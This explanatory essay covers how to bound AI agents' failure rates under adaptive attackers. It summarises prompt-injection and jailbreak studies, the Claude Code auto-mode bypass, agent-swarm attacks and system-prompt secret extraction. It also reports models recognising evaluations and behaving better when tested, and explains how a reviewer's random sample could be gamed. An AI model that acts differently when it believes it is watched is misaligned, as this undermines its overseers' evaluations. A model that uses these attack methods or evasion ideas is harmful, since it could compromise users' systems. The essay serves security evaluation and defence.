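An evaluator can estimate the effect of unfamiliar attacks in advance by leaving entire categories out of the training data. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) did this in *False Floors* for safety routers, which read each request and choose one of several models to answer it. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories.

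Their router predicted from the text of a request whether each model would respond harmfully. When they split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and testing, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.856. When they held out whole categories for testing, it fell to 0.651. Both figures are correct, and which one applies to a service depends on whether its future requests will come from familiar categories or new ones.

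The shift also made it harder to choose a single safe model. Bhatti and Vaddina picked the model with the lowest harm rate in training and compared it with the model that turned out to be best in testing:

| Models to choose from | Extra harm, random split | Extra harm, categories held out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 44 | 3.0 points | 11.3 points |

With random splits, the router did better on average than the best single model chosen in hindsight. But in 82% to 91% of the tests with categories held out, it sent every request to the model that had looked safest in training.

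The size of the effect is uncertain. The 11.3-point figure counts a response as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it. With one of those judges alone, the figure is 1.2 points. Excluding copyright requests also shrinks the gap between the two kinds of split for a choice of two models, from 4.1 points to 1.1. Only three of the seven safety datasets showed a clear effect in Bhatti and Vaddina's preregistered test.

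In a comparable test of the email agent, the company would tune its defences without any injections that use a particular trick, such as claiming to come from the IT department, and then test the agent on those injections. The result would predict performance against new tricks better than a random split would, but it would not bound that performance, because the testers already knew the tricks they left out.

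### When the system can recognise a test

A system can also behave differently because someone is testing it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would only have given a more precise estimate of emissions under test conditions.

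The argument about unseen inputs applies when some cue is present in every test and absent in use. Test inputs and real inputs then don't overlap, so test results don't limit how often a system that responds to the cue can fail in use. The classifier used to estimate Ben-David and colleagues' divergence distinguishes test inputs from real ones by cues of this kind, and a language model may detect them too.

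For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. That model is now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

There is some evidence that recognising a test can make a model behave better. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test made it misbehave more often in some evaluations. A model may therefore fail less often in a test that looks artificial than in deployment, even if the test covers the right topics in the right proportions.

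Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The email company can similarly have people check a random sample of the agent's real work, chosen after the agent has finished so that nothing marks those emails as a test. This gives a valid bound for the period the sample covers, but not for the following month. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that certificates in general bound a system's behaviour only during the assessment.

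## Why random sampling fails against an adversary who adapts

A test estimates the average success rate across the collection of attacks the testers chose. But once the company deploys its email agent, an attacker looks for one attack that works and then uses only that one.

### Average success and the best attack

Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the agent, and let D be the distribution the testers draw attacks from. The test estimates the average, Σ D(a)s(a). The attacker wants the largest s(a) among the attacks the threat model allows. That maximum can't be lower than the average, but it can be far higher. If 499 of 500 injections never work and one always does, the average success rate is 0.2%, but the best attack succeeds every time.

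This gap exists because the attacker chooses last, after the testers have chosen D and the company has deployed the agent. If the attacker also had to draw from D, the average would be the right number to report.

Theorists call an adversary *oblivious* rather than adaptive if it commits to all its moves in advance. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, point out that in the worst case this distinction matters only for algorithms that make random choices. Someone who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out all its responses beforehand. An attacker with a copy of a deterministic email agent could therefore test emails on the copy until one works and send only that one, leaving no failed attempts in the company's logs.

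Without further assumptions, no list of failed attacks limits how well the best attack can do. Suppose agent A resists every injection, and agent B is identical except that it obeys one particular 200-character text that isn't on the testers' list. Both agents produce the same test results, but the best attack always works against B. Any upper bound on the best attack's success rate that the testers compute from those results will be the same for both agents, so it is correct for B only if it is 100%. A longer list doesn't help, because some text will always be missing from it. Drawing the list at random doesn't help much either if the text that B obeys has almost no chance of being drawn.

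English test emails fail to bound an agent's errors in Portuguese for the same reason. Here, by contrast, a 0.3% bound on the average over D is correct for both agents, but it gives no information about the best attack.

Testers can bound the best attack if they know something about how the agent works. For example, if the agent read only the first three letters of each email, 17,576 tests would cover every possible attack in the English alphabet. If testers could prove that small changes in wording never alter the agent's behaviour, each test would cover all texts close to the one tested.

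### Random search and guided search

Suppose the attacks that work have total probability μ under D. An attacker who draws attacks at random from D then needs 1/μ tries on average to find one. The test result is informative about this attacker, because a thousand independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that μ is below 0.3%, which means more than 300 tries on average. That is little protection against an outsider who can send 10,000 messages. Even if μ is only 1 in 10,000, an outsider who draws this way has a 63% chance of at least one success.

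Feedback can make the search much shorter. Suppose an injection works only if the attacker gets ten choices right, such as the claimed sender, the tone and the file format, and each choice has ten options. Only one combination in ten billion works. A test of 1,000 random combinations will almost certainly find no failures, and an attacker who guesses at random has a one-in-a-million chance of success with 10,000 messages. But an attacker who can tell from the agent's replies how many choices were right can find the working combination in at most 91 messages, by changing one choice at a time and keeping each change that helps.

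If the replies reveal only whether the whole attack worked, the attacker can't tell when part of it is right and must guess among ten billion combinations. The two cases have the same μ, so a test on random attacks can't distinguish them. How quickly an attacker succeeds depends on what the agent's replies reveal, which random tests don't measure.

### A sampling game

Reviewing a random sample of the agent's real work seems to avoid the problem, because the sample then comes from the emails that the attacker actually sends. But the attacker might react to the reviews as well. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied this possibility as a game between a sampler and an adversary. Each round has three steps:

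1. The adversary submits an item, which can depend on everything that has happened so far.

2. The sampler keeps the item with a fixed probability p, using a fresh coin toss.

3. The adversary sees whether the sampler kept it.

The adversary tries to make the sample unrepresentative. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev fix a family of sets and call the sample an ε-approximation if, for every set in the family, the fraction of the sample in that set is within ε of the fraction of the whole stream in that set.

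Suppose the items are emails, each with a score between 0 and 1 that the sender can control exactly. The family consists of the sets "all scores up to b", one for each cutoff b. The adversary keeps a working range, starting with 0 to 1, and always sends an email whose score is at the midpoint. If the company reviews that email, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. Five rounds might go like this:

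| Round | Working range | Score sent | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | No |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.34375 | No |

The company has reviewed the scores 0.25 and 0.3125, which are the two lowest of the five. The reviewed scores are always the lowest, however the coins land, because each new score is above every score the company has reviewed and below every score it has skipped. Scores at or below 0.3125 therefore make up all of the sample but only 40% of the stream.

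The error grows as the company reviews a smaller share of the emails. If it reviews about 1,000 of 10,000, it gets the 1,000 lowest scores. Suppose it uses them to set the threshold for a conformal predictor meant to have 90% coverage. The 90th percentile of the sample is only the 9th percentile of the stream, so the prediction sets would contain the correct answer for about 9% of the emails.

The family of cutoffs has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for an infinite family. If the adversary had to fix all the emails in advance, a moderate sample would represent them well at every cutoff, however long the stream, but an adaptive adversary can make a sample of the same size as unrepresentative as possible.

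Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe the attack as "theoretical only" because it needs extremely precise numbers. Each round halves the range, so 10,000 rounds need scores with about 3,000 decimal digits. An ordinary 64-bit number allows at most 64 halvings. They also give a version that needs fewer digits, in which the adversary picks a point near the top of the range instead of the midpoint. Most emails go unreviewed, and each unreviewed email then removes only a thin slice of the range. If the company reviews 1% of 10,000 emails, this version needs about 240 digits.

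A long email can hold that much information, so a sender could bisect the alphabetical order of emails instead of a score. But few questions about an agent's safety depend on alphabetical order, and a sender is unlikely to control a more meaningful score to hundreds of digits.

### One fixed question is safe

The attack makes the sample misleading at a cutoff that nobody could have named beforehand, because the scores crowd towards a point that depends on the company's coin tosses. If someone names a cutoff before the game starts and the stream is long, nearly all the emails in both the stream and the sample will usually fall on the same side of it.

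Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that for any single set fixed in advance, such as all the emails on which a particular agent fails, a random sample is accurate even against an adaptive adversary with unlimited computing power. Their proof uses a *martingale*, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals its current value. Hoeffding's proof doesn't apply because it requires independent emails, and this adversary picks each one in response to the last.

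Suppose the company reviews each email with probability 10% and estimates the number of failures as ten times the number it finds. If the next email isn't a failure, the gap between this estimate and the true count stays the same. If it is, the gap rises by 9 with probability 10% and falls by 1 with probability 90%, so the expected change is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The adversary can decide when failures happen but can't push the expected gap in either direction. Martingale inequalities then show that the gap is unlikely to become large compared with the length of the stream.

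The proof requires each coin toss to be independent of the email and of everything before it. A company that reviews every tenth email would violate this requirement, and an attacker who noticed the pattern could send injections only in the other nine positions.

To make the sample accurate for every set in a finite family R at once, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev apply the union bound. For a sampler that keeps a fixed number k of emails, the required size is

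k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²,

where δ is the probability of an unrepresentative sample. This sampler starts with the first k emails, and then the i-th email replaces a random member of the sample with probability k/i. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, one fixed set needs about 3,000 emails. A million cutoffs need about 14,000, and one cutoff for each possible 64-bit number needs about 38,000.

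The formula resembles the one for an oblivious adversary, with the logarithm of the number of sets, ln|R|, in place of the VC dimension. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that some increase in sample size is unavoidable. They construct families with a VC dimension of 1 for which a sample much smaller than ln|R|/ln n fails, where n is the length of the stream.

### Mistake trees

The logarithm is infinite when the family is infinite, but some infinite families are still safe. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) found exactly which ones in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*. Their answer uses a quantity that Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s to study a different game. In that game, a learner guesses the labels of items one at a time, and an adversary reveals the correct label after each guess. The adversary can choose labels as it goes,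 as long as at least one rule in a given class fits all of them. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can always force.

The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the depth of its deepest complete *mistake tree*. Each branching point in the tree contains an item, and its two branches represent the two possible labels. For every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class must give each item on the path the label of the branch taken.

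Suppose there are eight rules, each of which flags refund requests at or above a cutoff, and the cutoffs are the whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $8. The tree starts with a request for $4. If the label is "flag", the cutoff is between $1 and $4, and the next item is $2. If the label is "don't flag", the cutoff is between $5 and $8, and the next item is $6. A third item identifies the cutoff. Whatever the learner guesses, the adversary can give the opposite label all three times and still have a rule that fits, so the dimension is 3.

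*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) notes that the remaining possible cutoffs always form an unbroken run. Each item can only split that run in two, so the dimension is the number of times the adversary can halve the list of cutoffs, which is 19 for a million cutoffs.

The VC dimension of these rules is still 1. VC dimension is defined using sets of items fixed in advance, whereas in a mistake tree the next item can depend on the earlier labels. The Littlestone dimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension, and it can be much larger.

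Littlestone's method, which *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) sets out, limits a learner's mistakes to the dimension of the class. The learner discards every rule that conflicts with a label it has seen. For each new item, it groups the remaining rules by the label they give and guesses the label whose group has the larger dimension. If the class has dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new item would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. After d mistakes the dimension is zero, and the learner makes no more.

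Alon and colleagues proved that a family has a sample size that works against every adaptive adversary, for streams of any length, if and only if its Littlestone dimension d is finite. The required size is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². They also observed that the bisection attack follows a path down a mistake tree, with "reviewed" and "not reviewed" in place of the labels.

For cutoffs on the real line, the walk down the tree can continue indefinitely. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree by placing the midpoint of an interval at the top, the midpoints of its two halves below it, and so on. There is always another number between two different numbers, so the tree can have any depth and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Therefore, no fixed sample size is enough for every stream.

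Some infinite families have a small Littlestone dimension. For example, the family of rules that each flag one exact text and nothing else has dimension 1, although there are infinitely many possible texts. Once the adversary labels a text "flag", only one rule remains, so the adversary can't force a second mistake. If an attacker finds one working injection and sends it often enough to make up a large share of the mail, it will make up about the same share of a moderate sample.

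At the other extreme, neural networks have infinite Littlestone dimension, according to *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020). A network on a real computer has only finitely many settings, but for one with a billion weights, the formula for finite families still gives a sample size of trillions of emails.

Noise can weaken the adversary. In their 2021 paper, Haghtalab and colleagues require the adversary to pick a distribution for each input instead of an exact value. That distribution can't make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution would. With this limit, a finite VC dimension is again enough for online learning, even if the adversary adapts its distributions to everything it has seen. In the sampling game, if noise spread each score over a width of 0.02, six halvings would make the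 working range narrower than the noise. The company can't easily impose such noise on text, because a sender controls every character.

### The theory in 2026

Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, survey the field that grew out of this work. They trace the failures to the false assumption that an algorithm's random choices are independent of its input. This assumption can also fail without an adversary. For example, people who follow a recommendation system's suggestions produce data that depend on its earlier random choices.

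The sampling game is a severe test because the adversary sees all of the sampler's memory. Much of the survey is about adversaries who see only an algorithm's answers. One defence in that setting is to use differential privacy to hide the algorithm's random choices from the adversary. Dwork and colleagues had used differential privacy to stop a developer from overfitting to a test set.

Proofs of this kind often replace an infinite class with a short list of predictors, chosen so that every rule in the class nearly agrees with one on the list. Against an adaptive adversary, the list must be fixed before the stream begins. Alon and colleagues couldn't show that a short list always exists, so they used a probability distribution over predictors instead. Shao and Tao (2026) settled the question in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, proving that a list of at most (C/ε)^d predictors is enough,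 where C is a constant and ε is the share of items on which a rule may disagree with its stand-in. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the stream.

### Testing before and after the attacker moves

These theorems apply to samples of a stream that the adversary has already sent. In most tests of AI systems, by contrast, testers draw their attacks before the adversary does anything. No sample size, whether based on the number of sets or the Littlestone dimension, extends such a test to attacks that the adversary invents later.

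The theorems apply more directly to reviews of live work, where they are fairly encouraging. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 emails in a day. After it finishes each one, the company makes a new random draw that gives the email a 10% chance of being reviewed. If the reviewers find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the agent failed on at most 28 emails that day. If there were 29 or more failures, the first 29 would all have had to go unreviewed, and the probability of that is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. This is true even if an attacker wrote every email and saw the result of each draw after it was made. The bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, the same as for 1,000 clean tests on ordinary mail, but it doesn't require the emails to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution.

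The guarantee from random sampling requires that reviewers recognise every failure and that the attacker can't predict which emails will be sampled. It also covers only the emails already sent, so an attacker who discovers a working injection at midnight can use it on every email the next morning.

A company that reviews a random 10% of its emails will miss a single leak of the payroll file nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the company would need to review 95% of its emails.

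Estimating one agent's failure rate from the reviewed emails answers a single question, fixed in advance. If the company also uses those emails to choose a new filter or move a threshold, the sample has to be accurate for every option it might choose, and the bisection attack becomes relevant again. The company can prevent the attack by making sure that senders can't tell which emails it reviewed. A delayed reply could reveal this, and so could blocking a sender after a review.

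None of this helps a company decide whether to launch the agent, because there is no live mail to sample yet. To learn about the best attack before launch, testers have to act as the attacker would, by studying the finished defence and searching for something that beats it.

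## What measured attack success rates say about an attacker who adapts

Several groups have tested finished defences by studying each one and searching for an attack that beats it. The attack success rates they measured are often many times higher than those the developers first reported.

### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

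The attacks all built on existing ideas. Each one repeatedly proposed prompts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. One used the model's gradients, and another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. The third was a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations, and the fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best.

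Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks with its own fixed attacks. Those attacks had an ASR as low as 1%, but the genetic search exceeded 95% against both defences. Human contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

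The attacks behind the two rates differed in effort as well as in method. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. They also tested most defences on the benchmarks from the original papers, so their results can't be used to rank the twelve defences. They checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the automatic scoring.

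They conclude that a defence isn't robust if any version of the loop beats it. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust, because it shows only that a particular attacker with a particular budget didn't succeed.

### Held-out tasks and held-out attacks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar jump in January 2025, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel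 booking, banking and the messaging service Slack.

CAISI measured the attacks on held-out tasks, so the 81% can't come from tailoring them to particular tasks. But testing one attack on new tasks doesn't show how well a different attack would do. If a tester had run the old attack on thousands of new office tasks, its ASR would have stayed near 11%, and the tester would not have learned that another attack could reach 81%.

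A company can easily make this mistake when testing its own defences. If the email company trains its agent to resist 50 known injections and then tests it with the same 50 in new emails, the score doesn't measure how well the agent resists other injections. Testing it with injections left out of training would help, but a real attacker can still study the finished agent before choosing an attack.

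### More than one attempt

An outsider can also keep sending the email agent the same injection until it works. CAISI tested repeated attempts at five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

Suppose a target fails on each attempt independently with probability θ. It survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. ASR@N is the share of targets that fail at least once in N attempts, so it is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ over all targets.

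The average attack success rate (ASR) on one attempt doesn't determine ASR@N, the share of targets broken within N attempts. Suppose the average is 1%. If each attempt on any target independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts per target will break about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of them. But if one target in a hundred breaks on every attempt and the others never break, 100 attempts per target will still break only 1%.

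These two cases are the extremes. For a given average, ASR@N is highest when every target is equally weak, because 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ rises more and more slowly as θ increases. It is lowest when each target either always fails or never does. With CAISI's average of 57% and 25 attempts, ASR@25 can therefore be anywhere from 57% to almost exactly 100%.

The measured 80% is near the middle of that range, so some targets must have been much more resistant than others. A target has at least an even chance of surviving 25 independent attempts only if its θ is about 2.7% or lower. CAISI's breakdown by goal also shows large differences. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program but seldom got it to steal a large amount of data. The low ASR for data theft doesn't make it a small risk, because the theft would do great harm.

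### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every target a thousand times takes a lot of compute. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller test to estimate how much vulnerability varies across targets, then predict ASR@N for large N. They studied jailbreaks, where each target is a harmful request.

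They assume that θ varies across targets according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over this distribution gives the share of targets that survive N attempts:

Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C · N^(−α).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) doesn't depend on N. The approximation holds when N is large. α sets how quickly the surviving share shrinks. If α is 1, doubling the attempts halves the surviving share. If α is 0.1, many targets have a θ close to zero, and doubling the attempts removes only about 7% of the survivors.

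The table shows how much this matters when the average ASR on one attempt is 1%:

| How weakness is spread | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target equally weak | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One target in a hundred always fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |

To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues attack each target n times and count the successes. They find the values of α and β that make those counts most likely, then calculate

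ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

For example, if 100 attempts break 40% of the targets and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts will break about 70%.

Predictions of ASR@1,000 based on 100 attempts per target had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline had an average error of 12.04 points. The paper also reports that which attack is more dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to the text had a lower success rate than a rival attack with one attempt, but a higher one with 15.

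The fitted values of α and β apply only to the targets, attack and judge that produced them. An automatic judge's false alarms accumulate over many attempts, so some of the predicted rise in attack success may not be real.

The model's assumption that a target's θ never changes is a bigger limitation for adaptive attacks. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who sends random variations of a prompt, but one who learns from each failure can increase θ along the way. A test of random variations may therefore greatly underestimate what a thousand adaptive attempts would achieve.

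The model also fails when a test finds no successful attacks. The fitted α then goes to zero, and the model predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. Some tests of the strongest systems now find no successful attacks, so a developer could easily run into this problem.

### 720 failures and an attack that worked

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can read web pages and run commands on a user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action instead of the user being asked to approve it, and blocks anything that looks dangerous or contrary to the user's wishes. Other detectors scan incoming text for signs of injection.

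Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and withheld them from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If the 720 attempts on a model were independent, the 95% upper bound on its ASR would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 4.1%. The bound would be even higher if several scenarios used the same trick.

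Both numbers are bounds on the average attack success rate of attacks like these 72. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to the three models tested. This also means the test didn't include a search for the best attack on Opus 5 in auto mode.

It is hard to tell from this result how much auto mode itself helps, because Anthropic's latest models had an average ASR of only 0.09% without it. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if there were three models with 720 attempts each. The test shows a clear difference between companies on these attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 19.03% with full access and 5.83% in a mode that also reviews actions automatically.

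Anthropic published other tests in which auto mode did fail. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier initially missed 12% of them. Anthropic improved it using some of the attacks, while Apollo kept a separate set secret. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across both sets fell to 7%. Because the test held out some attacks, it is better evidence of improvement than a test on new tasks alone would have been.

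In another experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who had to approve or reject the same commands blocked 13.6%. The day after the announcement, Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result.

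Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Rehberger had built a website to test the 0% result. When a user asked Claude Code to summarise the site, the agent could end up running the attacker's code through a series of actions that each looked reasonable.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a second variant worked in three of five and four of five. The exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in five runs is about 15% to 95%. Combining all three versions gives ten successes in 15 runs and an interval of 38% to 88%, but they were different attacks and may not share one success rate. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger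 considers the results representative of a motivated attack but "not comprehensive".

These runs are far too few to measure the attack success rate precisely, but one genuine success is enough to show that the best attack on auto mode works more than 0% of the time.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which replied that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and said the real security boundary was operating-system isolation together with limits on network access. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", although the 0% figure attracted more attention.

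The two results are compatible because the 0% is an average over 72 attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimised against another model, while the 60% to 80% comes from attacks that Rehberger designed for this system. If the test had included one of Rehberger's attacks as a 73rd scenario, and it had worked in eight of ten runs, the ASR would have risen only to 1.1%.

The attack may also not be a classic prompt injection. Willison later agreed with a reader that it isn't, because the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. A test could therefore measure perfectly how often a model obeys injected instructions and still miss this attack, even though it runs the attacker's code on the user's computer.

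In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode, the defence, blocked the command. An attack success rate counts these runs as successful attacks, but it doesn't show that auto mode prevented Claude from limiting the damage.

### People against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user.

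The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so roughly 60 succeeded. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so even at 0.5%, attackers found a working attack in about a third of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

If all 37 scenarios had been equally hard and received equal numbers of attempts, at least one attack on Opus 4.5 would have succeeded in about 30 of them. Attacks actually succeeded in 13, which suggests that weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios, as in CAISI's test. But participants could choose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference.

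In the competition, attacks that had already worked once were also much more likely to succeed than an average attempt. When the organisers repeated attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% because it included all the failed attempts.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also transferred best, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set made from attacks on weaker models could therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

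Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see more of the agent's conversation than most real attackers would. But a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often, so the rates aren't a mathematical bound. They also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in deployment.

### A swarm of attacking agents

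By autumn 2026, attacks saved from this competition rarely worked on the best new models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether a new attacker could do better.

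The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents write injections, try them on the target model and share what they learn. Each agent can make 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of up to 320. The target model is partway through a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attack succeeds if the model makes an unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure, with almost exactly the details the attackers specified.

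The table shows how many of 100 scenarios the attackers broke:

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first column. Two weaker attackers, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, also failed in all 100 scenarios. A developer who had tested it only against these three could have reported three perfect scores. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

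The increase from 13 to 34 broken scenarios is also larger than the Beta model can predict. If each scenario had a fixed θ and the attempts were independent, the expected number of broken scenarios couldn't grow faster than the number of attempts, so going from 150 attempts to 320 would raise 13 to at most about 28. With only 100 scenarios, the excess could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if the attackers were learning as they went.

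Several features of the test favoured the attackers. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. The attackers received a score showing how close each attempt had come, while an outsider writing to an email agent would usually see only its reply. The attackers' goals were also harmless, because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source. A model therefore couldn't resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous, and one that falls for these attacks might still refuse to do something harmful, such as leak a payroll file.

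A smaller experiment left the outside defences on and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and GLM-5.3, a model with public weights, as the attacker. The attack broke six scenarios within 25 attempts, while an existing public attack tool broke two. The email company's agent might therefore do better than the main results suggest, but these defences didn't stop every attack on an older model, even when the attacker had few attempts.

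### A filter with no recorded leaks

Adaptive testing doesn't always find a successful attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues hid three secrets, such as a database access code, in the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another copy of the model had up to 500 rounds to extract them. It wrote ten prompts per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

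Five of the defences relied on warnings to the model, special formatting or screening of the user's messages. All five failed:

| Defence | Rounds before a serious leak | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after other text | 277 | 2,770 |

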